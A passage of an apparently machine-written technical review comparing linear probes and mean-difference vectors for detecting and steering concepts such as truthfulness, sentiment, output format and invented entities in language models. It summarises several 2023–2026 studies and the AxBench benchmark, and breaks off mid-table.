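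With eight rays, the probe edit's index rose from +0.21 at a fidelity of 0.00 to +0.55 at 0.41, which counts as a success. With 128 rays, it rose only from −0.02 to +0.20. When the eight-ray model had access to the whole history after it received the viewpoint, the index fell to −0.79. Linear directions can therefore steer the same kind of property in one model but not in another, depending on what the training task requires the model to keep in a single activation.

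## Truthfulness and sentiment in three language models

To measure the truthfulness of a language model's answers, researchers track how steering changes the probabilities of known answers, or have another model rate the text. These methods are less exact than computing a molecule's properties with software or using the rules of Othello to determine legal moves. Sadeghi and Becker used word and answer probabilities to test a range of directions between a probe's weight vector and the mean difference. In all three of their models, the directions that steered best differed from those that detected truthfulness and sentiment best, and lay closer to the mean difference.

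### Earlier comparisons

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They fitted a linear probe to the output of each of LLaMA-7B's attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between positions in the text. The best probe classified answers as true or false with 83.3% accuracy, while many others hardly beat chance. The researchers then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes each time the model generated a token. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1%. The probes were useful for choosing the heads, but shifting along their weight vectors worked substantially worse than shifting along the mean difference.

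Marks and Tegmark reached a similar conclusion with simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." To find where the model stores a statement's truth, they copied single activations from a true statement into the model's processing of a false one, and measured how far its answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, had a strong effect. They then fitted probes to these activations using logistic regression and the mean difference. The two were about equally accurate, but the mean difference had more influence on whether the model treated a statement as true.

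They also weakened one confound by combining statements about cities with and without "not". In the statements without "not", the correlation between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text is 0.85. In those with "not", it is −0.63. Using both sets therefore makes it less likely that a direction that only tracks probable text will be mistaken for a truth direction.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a theoretical argument for the mean difference. Let h₊ and h₋ be the activations for a desired and an undesired response to the same prompt. Their theorem shows that the mean difference, which is the average of h₊ − h₋, is the fixed shift v from h₋ to h₊ that minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖². This follows because an average always minimises squared error. The theorem doesn't involve the later layers, so it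 can't establish which vector changes the output most.

Im and Li also tested seven behaviours, such as refusal and wealth seeking, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On multiple-choice questions, steering with the mean difference gave the target answer an average probability of 71%, compared with 56% for a classifier's weight vector, and it did better on every behaviour. But the classifier's vector was much shorter, even where the two directions were similar. They multiplied each vector by at most 3, so part of the gap may come from the difference in step size. On open-ended questions, where GPT-4 rated the answers, the classifier's vector had the larger effect for three of the seven behaviours.

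When the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, steering with the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour. A fixed shift that moves undesired activations onto desired ones also moves activations that were already in the right place.

### A family of directions between probe and mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker went beyond comparing two vectors by building a continuous family of directions:

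w(λ) ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ_W is the within-class covariance, I is the identity matrix, and every w(λ) has length 1. When λ is very large, Σ_W hardly matters and w(λ) points along Δμ. As λ gets smaller, the formula corrects more strongly for the spread within each class. If Σ_W is invertible, λ = 0 gives the Fisher discriminant.

Suppose Δμ = (3, 1) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated within the classes, with variances 9 and 1. The formula then divides each coordinate of Δμ by its variance plus λ:

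| λ | Direction before rescaling | First coordinate relative to second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3/9, 1/1) | 0.33 |
| 5 | (3/14, 1/6) | 1.29 |
| very large | proportional to (3, 1) | 3 |

The classes differ most in the first coordinate, but it is also noisier. The noise makes it less useful for telling the classes apart, so a probe gives it little weight, while the mean difference does not account for noise.

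The natural unit for λ is τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, which is 5 in the example. At λ = τ, the formula gives equal weight to the measured covariance and to one with the same total variance spread evenly over all directions. Values of λ must be expressed in this unit to be comparable between models, because τ is about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

In the experiments, the activations have more coordinates than there are examples, so Σ_W has no inverse. As λ approaches zero, w(λ) therefore approaches the part of Δμ perpendicular to all variation within the training classes. This direction separates the training examples perfectly, but it relies partly on chance features of the sample, so the best probe for new examples needs a moderate λ.

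### Why the side effects must be equal

Vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, depending on their direction. If one direction steers more strongly than another at the same length, it may simply be changing the model's behavior more overall. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at strengths that cause the same side effect on text unrelated to the concept.

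They replace the activation h by h + a‖h‖w, so a strength of a = 0.1 means a step one tenth as long as the activation itself. They measure the side effect on 200 sentences from Wikipedia articles as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before steering (p₀) and after it (p₁):

K = average of Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p₁)

The sum runs over all tokens the model could produce next, and K is 0 if steering changes none of their probabilities. For each model and concept, the permitted K is the value that the mean difference produces at a = 0.1, or at a = 0.01 in Gemma, whose activations are far longer. The permitted values lie between 0.0013 and 0.0028. These interventions are gentle, since moving a choice between two tokens from 50–50 to 53–47 gives a K of 0.0018.

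This rule helps the probe because, at λ = τ, the same budget allows a step along the probe direction 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as one along the mean difference. The probe would have looked weaker in a comparison at equal length. However, two steps with equal side effects on neutral sentences may still cause different amounts of disruption elsewhere, such as in the questions being answered or in long generated texts.

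### Detection and steering in three models

Sadeghi and Becker steered LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer a little before the middle. For truthfulness, they used 5,882 TruthfulQA answers labelled true or false. They computed the directions from half of the questions and tested them on the other half. They measured how much steering changed the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to that of the most likely false one.

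The sentiment experiment used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. Each prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The experiment measured how steering changed the odds of eight positive words such as "great" against eight negative ones such as "terrible".

Detection worked best near λ = τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The table gives a range where the best direction could not be distinguished from its neighbours.

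| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 |
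| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 |

For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe, which is at 3τ in LLaMA and Qwen, had 99% to 111% of the mean difference's effect. A probe with an AUROC of 0.96 can therefore steer poorly for one concept while a similarly accurate probe steers well for another.

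Gemma shows the opposite mismatch. Its mean difference for truthfulness has an AUROC of 0.596. If the scores are normally distributed, the average scores for true and false answers lie about a third of a standard deviation apart, compared with 2.6 standard deviations for the best probe. Yet steering along this mean difference, which a test of detection alone would have ruled out, changed Gemma's answers about as much as the corresponding direction changed Qwen's.

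Much of the pattern can be explained by assuming that only the part of a step along Δμ affects the output. The predicted effect, as a fraction of the mean difference's effect, is then the cosine between w(λ) and Δμ multiplied by the ratio of the step length the budget permits along w(λ) to the length it permits along Δμ. At the probe end, the cosines are between 0.25 and 0.46. With a cosine of 0.3 and a step 1.4 times as long, for example, the predicted effect is 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 of the mean difference's. Across the whole family, these predictions correlate with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00.

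The predicted sizes are less reliable than the predicted shape. For sentiment in Qwen at λ = 100τ, the predicted value is 1.19 but the measured value is 1.51, so some of the movement perpendicular to the mean difference must also affect sentiment. In Gemma, the predictions are too low throughout. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's mean difference that is useful for neither detecting nor steering the concept.

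All these directions come from a formula, but most researchers train their probes by logistic regression, which can give a direction outside this family. The results also cover few concepts and models, and a change in log-likelihood may not change the model's answer.

### What happens when the texts match

For sentiment, an intermediate direction did better than either end of the family. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on half of the test reviews and measured its effect on the other half, where it was 27% to 56% larger than the mean difference's. For truthfulness, the largest gain over the mean difference was 9.6%, just under the 10% threshold they had set in advance.

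For sentiment, they computed the directions from activations at the end of the first 120 words of a review, but steered at the end of the shorter prompt. Because of this mismatch, they repeated the experiment with directions computed from the steering prompts. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompts.

| Concept and model | Effect at λ = τ, original texts | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts | Chosen direction, original texts | Chosen direction, matched texts |
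|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

All values are relative to the effect of the mean difference. With matched texts, the gain for sentiment disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also steered sentiment much more weakly with these texts.

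A likely reason is that a mean difference computed at the end of a long review includes shifts that are specific to that text position and don't affect sentiment in the steering prompt. If these shifts lie in high-variance directions, a moderate λ reduces them, which makes the intermediate direction look better. A mean difference computed at the steered position has less of this kind of shift to remove. The LLaMA results fit this explanation, because the matched mean difference had a larger effect than the original one (1.04 compared with 0.85) with half the side effect. In Qwen, the mean difference did not improve, and part of the gain remained. The matched experiment also used shorter texts to compute the directions, so the change of position is not the only possible cause.

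The exception for truthfulness is Gemma, where the direction at λ = τ now steered 1.30 times as strongly as the mean difference. This is mostly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 without the instruction. In all six combinations, the best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The loss in steering strength from using the probe is far less stable than this pattern.

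### Results across layers

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the original comparison at ten depths in each model. The best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all.

As in Othello, probes could still detect truthfulness in late layers, where changing it had little effect. At layer 14 of LLaMA, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.960, and steering with the mean difference raised the margin of the true answer by 0.333. At layer 28 the AUROC was still 0.937, but the steering effect fell to 0.011, even though the permitted side effect was almost five times as large. By contrast, the mean difference steered sentiment at least as strongly at layer 28 as at layer 14, so the layer at which steering works has to be found separately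 for each concept.

For truthfulness, the advantage of an intermediate direction also depended on the layer. In LLaMA, it failed the 10% test at layer 14 but passed at layers 16 and 18. Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating activations towards a direction instead of adding it. In the four combinations where rotation could reach the same side effect, the best steering directions were again closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

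### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

Researchers sometimes want to reuse a direction from one language model in another. The two models have different coordinates and often different numbers of them, so this requires a map between their activations. Sadeghi and Becker ran the same neutral texts through both models and fitted an affine map from the activations of model A to those of model B:

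h_B ≈ M h_A + c

A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the constant c cancels and a step δ in A becomes Mδ in B. A probe instead has to give the same score to corresponding activations. Let N be the matrix of a second map, fitted from B back to A. Up to a constant, the score of A's probe is then

w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B

and the weight vector to use in B is Nᵀw. These rules correspond to the different ways in which displacements and probes change under a change of coordinates. If N were the exact inverse of M, they would agree for every vector only if M preserved all lengths and angles.

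The three models form six ordered pairs, which gives 12 comparisons across the two concepts. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own AUROC above chance. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the mean difference kept a smaller share than the probe did.

Using the wrong rule often ruined the transfer. Probes that Sadeghi and Becker moved into Gemma with the rule for steering vectors kept at most 17% of their above-chance AUROC. Gemma's mean differences, moved into the other two models with the rule for probes, had between −13% and 7% of the normal steering effect, compared with 62% to 81% under the correct rule. This is a practical reason to record whether a published vector is meant for reading or for steering.

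The evidence that probes transfer better is weaker than the count of 11 out of 12 suggests, because AUROC changes little when an excellent probe gets somewhat worse. The transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of the original distance between the class averages, measured in standard deviations, and by this measure they did better than the steering vectors in nine comparisons. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than the neutral ones, with an R² of 0.13 to 0.47 compared with 0.48 to 0.70. Some of the lost steering effect may therefore come from the maps and not from differences in how the models represent the concepts.

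### When regularised probes steer well

Sadeghi and Becker also steered their models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions, and the probe did well. They gave each model 4,000 questions and computed directions from whether any of its six answers to each question was correct. On questions where the model gave varying wrong answers, the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points. The best probe's effect was 73% to 100% as large. A random direction with the same side effect raised the share by 1 to 9 points. When a model kept repeating the same wrong answer, even the mean difference added only 2 to 5 points.

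Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recommend regularised probes for steering in general. In *RAPTOR*, they fit a logistic regression to standardised activations and choose the penalty strength that gives the best accuracy on validation examples. Across six models and six datasets, this probe classified 86.6% of test examples correctly at its best layer, about 4 percentage points more than the mean difference. When they left out part of the data, its direction changed less than that of a logistic probe with a fixed penalty, but the mean difference changed even less on average.

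Gao and colleagues choose the steering step at each layer so that the probe's probability reaches 0.9999, or 0.0001 when steering away from the concept. The affine identity gives the required step directly from the probe's log-odds before steering, so the 100% success rate they report for every dataset follows from arithmetic. This success does not guarantee that the text expresses the concept. In one of their examples, after steering towards hate speech, the model wrote "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society."

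In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues steered the sentiment of continuations of neutral film-review prompts, and a language model rated the continuations without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the target sentiment scored 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with directions from Gaussian Concept Subspace (an earlier method that models a concept as a distribution over directions), and 2.88 with Gao and colleagues' probe. Text quality was about the same for both methods. The probe direction therefore moved sentiment toward the target, but the scores stayed near the bottom of the scale. They also cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every method gave a valid result.

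This experiment doesn't include the mean difference, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the mean difference often steers better. It also doesn't show whether validation accuracy is a good way to choose the penalty. In the family that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the λ that gave the most accurate direction was much smaller than the λ that gave the best steering direction.

A stronger penalty would not turn Gao and colleagues' probe into the mean difference either. As the penalty grows, the weights on standardised activations become proportional to Δμⱼ/σⱼ, where σⱼ is the standard deviation of coordinate j. Converting them to the original coordinates means dividing by σⱼ again, which gives Δμⱼ/σⱼ². Coordinates that vary widely therefore count for less than in the mean difference.

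## Output format and invented entities: detection with and without control

In the experiments on truthfulness and sentiment, steering with a probe's direction usually had some effect, though often less than steering with the mean difference. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studies two behaviours of a smaller model, Gemma 2-2B-it, for which the results differed more. A single direction could both detect and remove an unwanted output format. For questions about places and people, a linear probe distinguished invented ones from real ones without error, but steering with the mean difference made the model fabricate more answers. The paper concludes that detecting and acting are separate computations, but its results only partly support this.

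### Removing code fences

A language model scores each token by multiplying the last activation by that token's row of output weights, so adding the row to the activation raises the token's score. Galeone and colleagues use this fact to build directions without labelled examples. They average the rows of tokens that often open one kind of response, subtract the average for tokens that open the opposite kind, and scale the result to length 1.

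When asked for JSON, a structured data format, Gemma always put its output inside a code fence, the pair of markers that sets off code in formatted text. It never used fences when the prompt forbade them. The format direction is the row for the opening brace that starts clean JSON, minus the row for the three backticks that open a fence.

Adding 3.5 times this direction at layers 20 to 25, the last six of the model's 26, removed the fence from every answer to 32 simple arithmetic questions. All the answers were still valid JSON and correct. None of 100 random directions or ten directions built from unrelated pairs of tokens had this effect.

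The same direction also separates fenced from clean answers almost perfectly. This is close to true by construction, because near the output the direction measures which of the two opening tokens has the higher score. Galeone and colleagues built a second detector from the activations of fenced and clean answers, and it was nearly perpendicular to the first. The format case therefore shows that one vector can both detect and steer, but not that a detector fitted to activations would find the direction that steers.

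### How an affine change produces a step

Below a strength of 2.5, every answer had a fence, and above 3.5 none did. An affine response would suggest that half the strength removes half the fences. But a step in the output is compatible with an affine change inside the model. Let m₀ be the score of the brace minus the score of the fence before steering. If we ignore the rescaling before the output, steering changes this margin to

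m(α) = m₀ + kα

where k is a constant. A model that always picks the higher-scoring token switches at α = −m₀/k. Even if the model samples, the switch can be abrupt, because the probability of the brace relative to the fence is an S-shaped function of the margin. With m₀ = −30 and k = 10, for example, it is 0.7% at α = 2.5, 50% at α = 3 and 99.3% at α = 3.5. The 32 questions are very similar, so their thresholds probably lie close together. More varied prompts would spread the thresholds out, and the share of fenced answers would fall more gradually.

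In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used a mean-difference vector to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's yes-or-no answers towards personas such as narcissism. The log-odds of the answer matching the persona rose linearly with steering strength, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve that was nearly straight only for strengths between −1 and 1. Examples of the persona in the prompt added to the same log-odds. The strength at which the matching answer becomes more likely than not therefore depends on the prompt, even when the same direction is used for every prompt.

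The pattern does not hold for very large steps. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove for a simplified model that the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases, and they observed mostly such curves in eleven language models. They also prove that as the strength keeps growing, a transformer's output stops depending on the prompt, because the normalisation before the output removes everything except the steering direction. For the same reason, image generators that rescale their input vectors turn every face into the same extreme face when the step is large enough.

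Average scores can hide a threshold in steering strength. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), responses at intermediate strengths tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so a middling average described few of them. If a traversal stops below the threshold, the direction will wrongly appear to do nothing. Recording the log-odds of the relevant tokens at each strength would show the approach to the threshold before any output changes.

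### Questions about things that do not exist

For the second behaviour, Galeone and colleagues asked 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. A linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out questions from layer 5 onwards. Some of this separation may come from the names themselves, since the length of the name's input embedding, which exists before the model computes anything, classified 83% of the entities correctly. One attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which suggests that the signal tracks how familiar a name is.

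They then compared three directions:

- The mean difference between activations for invented and real entities separates the groups perfectly.
- The vocabulary detector promotes cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and "There" over confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". It also separates the groups almost perfectly.
- The refusal direction promotes tokens such as "No" and "cannot" over tokens such as "Yes" and "The". They treat it as the direction that controls whether the model declines.

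The mean difference has a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, and the vocabulary detector has a cosine of 0.12 with it. The two detectors have a cosine of 0.11 with each other, so many different directions can detect the same property.

Steering with the mean difference made the model decline less often, which is consistent with the small negative cosine between the mean difference and the refusal direction. Near the output, activations for invented entities average 24.9 units lower along the refusal direction than those for real ones. This gap is the dot product of the mean difference and the refusal direction, so adding the mean difference moves an activation slightly away from declining.

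The vocabulary detector worked better, so "failed control" fairly describes only the mean difference. On 100 questions about invented entities, the detector cut fabricated answers from about 70% to about 40%, without making the model decline any of 50 questions about real ones. Its direction comes from the words that cautious answers begin with, so it is as much an output direction as the refusal direction is.

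Sadeghi and Becker used a mean-difference vector to make models answer "I don't know" more often, so the mean difference can work as a steering vector for this kind of behaviour.

### Is the model copying the name?

Galeone and colleagues propose that the detection signal has little influence because the output mainly reflects a mechanism that copies the entity's name. When they applied the output weights to the activation at layer 25, the most probable token for the Norlandia question was "Nor", at about 99%. Removing the detection component left this prediction essentially unchanged. The rest of the activation was typically about 12 times as long as the detection component.

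A ratio of 12 doesn't show that the component is unusually small, because in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the part of a random vector perpendicular to a given direction is typically about 48 times as long as the part along it. Galeone and colleagues also found the imbalance for questions about real entities, which the model answers correctly, so it can't by itself explain fabrication. Their readout is also hard to reconcile with the model's answers. If "Nor" had a probability of 99% at the output, nearly every answer would begin with it, but they list "The" and "In" as the most frequent first tokens of fabricated answers.

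Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, offer an explanation that does not involve copying. In ten language models, they took the score of the strongest token that begins an answer and subtracted the score of the strongest token that begins an admission of not knowing. This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the network that promote answering act in earlier layers, and parts that promote abstaining act later and often too weakly to reverse the decision. Amplifying the abstaining parts by a factor of up to 1,000 barely reduced the number of unwarranted answers.

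Where the intervention is applied matters too. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a sparse autoencoder feature, also in Gemma 2 2B, that is active mainly on names the model does not recognise. They added its direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, with a step about twice as long as the activation. The model then declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. A feature chosen for detection can therefore control this behaviour if its direction is added at a suitable site with a very large step.

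Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the steering effect, but only by pushing the feature beyond the range of values it takes on natural questions. Values within that range barely changed how often the model declined. Outside it, later layers may respond in ways they normally do not. Che and Li also tested the mean-difference direction between known and unknown entities at layer 15. Giving a known entity an unknown entity's value along this direction had a weak effect in Gemma but a strong one in Llama 3.1 8B.

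### A rotation of 15 degrees

Galeone and colleagues tried to combine detection and control by rotating the vocabulary detector towards the refusal direction:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_det + sin θ · d_⊥

Here d_det is the detector and d_⊥ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it, scaled to length 1. At 15°, the new direction has a cosine of 0.97 with the detector, and its cosine with the refusal direction rises from 0.12 to about 0.37.

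Galeone and colleagues compared angles on 20 questions about invented entities, at steering strength 15. The model declined 60% of the questions without steering. With steering, it declined 90% at 15° and 45°, 85% with the pure detector and at 30° and 60°, and 80% at 90°. Each question accounts for 5 percentage points, so the differences are too small to show which angle is best, as they acknowledge. The pure detector also did slightly better than the direction at 90°, which is the supposed control direction alone.

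They then tested the 15° direction on 115 new questions. "Obvious" invented entities have names that sound made up, while "subtle" ones have plausible names, such as the Treaty of Valmora in a question about who signed it.

| Questions | Number | Outcome measured | Without steering | 15° direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, obvious | 30 | declined | 40% | 73% |
| Invented, subtle | 30 | declined | 13% | 60% |
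| Real, easy | 25 | answered correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Real, obscure | 20 | answered correctly | 100% | 95% |
| Real, with invented-sounding names | 10 | answered correctly | 60% | 60% |

The gains are large, and steering made the model wrongly decline only one of the 55 questions about real entities. But with 30 questions per group, the 60% result has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 75%. The test shows that the rotated vector steers the model, but it did not include the pure detector or the pure refusal direction for comparison. The rotation may have contributed nothing, since the unrotated detector had already helped on the easier questions.

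### Why the cosine does not predict steering

The cosine between the vocabulary detector and the refusal direction was similar in all four instruction-tuned models that Galeone and colleagues tested, from 0.12 to 0.20. They take this as evidence of a stable geometric pattern, since chance would give about 0.02. But they used the same word lists for every model, and the lists overlap. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", but they differ on "It", which the detector promotes and the refusal direction opposes. If all token rows were perpendicular and had equal length, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. Real token rows are not exactly perpendicular, but much of the agreement between models may come from the lists.

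Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between a detector and the steering direction does not predict which behaviours the detector can steer. For both format and invented entities, a detector built from activations has a cosine near zero with the steering direction. The apparent cosine of 1 for format arises because the same vector serves as both detector and steering direction. The models also behave differently despite similar cosines. Gemma 2-2B-it fabricates most answers about invented entities, whereas Llama-3.2-1B declines to answer. Gemma 2-9B-it has almost the same cosine as the 2B model but resists steering.

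Steering can still work when the cosine between the probe's weight vector and the control direction is low, because a longer step can compensate. With a cosine of 0.12, a step along the weight vector must be 8.3 times as long as a step along the control direction to move the same distance in that direction. Whether this works depends on how the rest of the step affects the output, which the cosine doesn't measure.

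As an alternative, they suggest checking whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The format direction detects its behaviour almost perfectly, while the refusal direction separates invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This test is based on two behaviours, and Sadeghi and Becker's results include a counterexample in Gemma-3-12B-it, where the mean difference for truthfulness steered well but detected truth poorly.

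### Correct reasoning in a number puzzle

A direction for correct reasoning would be especially useful, since adding it might improve answers to any problem. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for one in a model with 3 million parameters. They trained it on a puzzle that involves combining six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes out each step and can go back to an earlier state when it gets stuck. It solved 71% of its test problems.

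Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC above chance early in the solution and about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then steered with probe weights, mean differences, and vectors optimised directly to make a correct final answer more likely. They varied the layer, text position and strength of the steering, and compared steered and unsteered solutions to the same 256 or 512 problems.

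No method helped consistently. Across all 22 attention heads, steering with probe weights corrected 3 of 256 answers and made 7 correct answers wrong. In the best attention-head cases, the mean difference corrected 5 and made 4 wrong, while an optimised vector corrected 5 and made 3 wrong. Steering repeatedly during a solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

With so few changed answers, the tests rule out a large improvement but could miss a gain of one or two percentage points. The high AUROC is also less impressive than it seems, because much of the evidence about success is already written down by the end of a solution. A more basic problem is that the right step depends on the numbers in the puzzle, so multiplication may lead to the solution in one puzzle but not in the next. A fixed vector can make some kinds of step more likely, but it does not specify which numbers to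 combine.

Because the optimised vectors failed, it is less likely that the researchers just chose the wrong formula for the direction. A useful vector could still exist. The optimisation kept the earlier steps fixed and only raised the probability of a correct final expression, so it could have missed a vector that improved the search.

### Giving in to an objection

Language models often abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction corresponding to this behavior in eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked factual questions and then objected in one of four ways, for example by citing an expert or expressing disappointment. For questions on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, they computed the mean difference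 in activations between the two outcomes.

Detection was much weaker than for invented entities, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.78 on held-out questions. Only the three largest models passed the 0.70 threshold that Aamir and Bin Adil had set in advance. For a given question, the two outcomes always followed different kinds of objection, so the direction may partly encode the user's wording.

They removed the direction instead of adding it. If u is the direction scaled to length 1, the intervention replaces each activation z with

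z − (u·z)u

at every layer. The size of the change depends on the input, so this tests whether the model relies on the direction and leaves open whether adding it would steer.

| Model | AUROC | Change in the share of correct answers abandoned for wrong ones, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
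| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction reduced this kind of capitulation by about a quarter. Aamir and Bin Adil infer that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction has a causal effect. Three models are little evidence for this, and the intervals for the two Qwen models overlap so much that their effects may not differ. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found no such relation among five behavioural traits. There, the direction from a probe with an R² of 0.737 redirected behaviour, but the direction from one with an R² of 0.795 did not.

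## Fifty concepts tested across many contexts

Truthfulness, sentiment and output format are only a few concepts, so results about them may not be typical. The AxBench benchmark compares steering methods on 500 concepts. Linear probes detected these concepts well, but steering with the probes' weights hardly worked. Shafran and Geva (2026) investigated why in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, using 50 concepts from the benchmark's list. They split the effect of a small push into three factors that all depend on the text the model is processing. The same direction can therefore promote a concept in one sentence and suppress it in another.

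### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took its concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features in two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples. Half were GPT-4o-mini's answers to instructions, written to include the concept, and half were Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions. Because the two classes were written by different models, both a probe and a mean difference can pick up GPT-4o-mini's style as well as the concept. The detection test partly guards against this with harder negative examples, in which GPT-4o-mini uses a related word in a different sense.

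In the steering test, Gemma answers everyday instructions while a method changes its activations. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any rating makes the score zero. Each concept has ten instructions. Five are used to choose the best of 14 steering strengths, and the other five are used to calculate the score.

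The table gives averages over two layers in each model. For detection, "prompting" means asking a language model to rate the text. For steering, it means prefacing the request with an instruction to include the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
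| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

A method would score 0.098 if about one answer in twenty were perfect and the rest scored zero. The probe detects concepts as well as the mean difference does, but its steering score is less than half as high. Choosing autoencoder features for detection didn't improve steering either. ReFT-r1 also learns a single vector for each concept, but trains it both to detect the concept and to make the positive answers more likely when the model's activations move along it. ReFT-r1's steering score is more than five times the probe's, with almost the same AUROC.

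Detection is also easier in this benchmark than the AUROCs suggest. A classifier that uses only word counts, not the model's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914.

The probe's poor steering score may be partly due to its step size. Wu and colleagues scale every direction to length 1, then multiply it by the steering factor and by the largest value the activations reach along it. Probe weights tend to be small along directions where activations vary widely, so this rule can give the probe shorter steps. Choosing the best factor for each concept partly compensates, but Wu and colleagues, unlike Sadeghi and Becker, don't compare methods at equal levels of side effects.

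### Where the scores stand now

Steering methods have since outscored prompting on this benchmark. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained vectors to reproduce the changes in the model's activations caused by a prompt that asks for the concept. Their best method, A-PSR, acts at every layer and computes a separate steering strength for each token. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network called FLAS that reads a description of the concept and moves each activation in three small steps, recomputing the direction each time. Except for A-PSR, the scores below are for layer 20.

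| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 |
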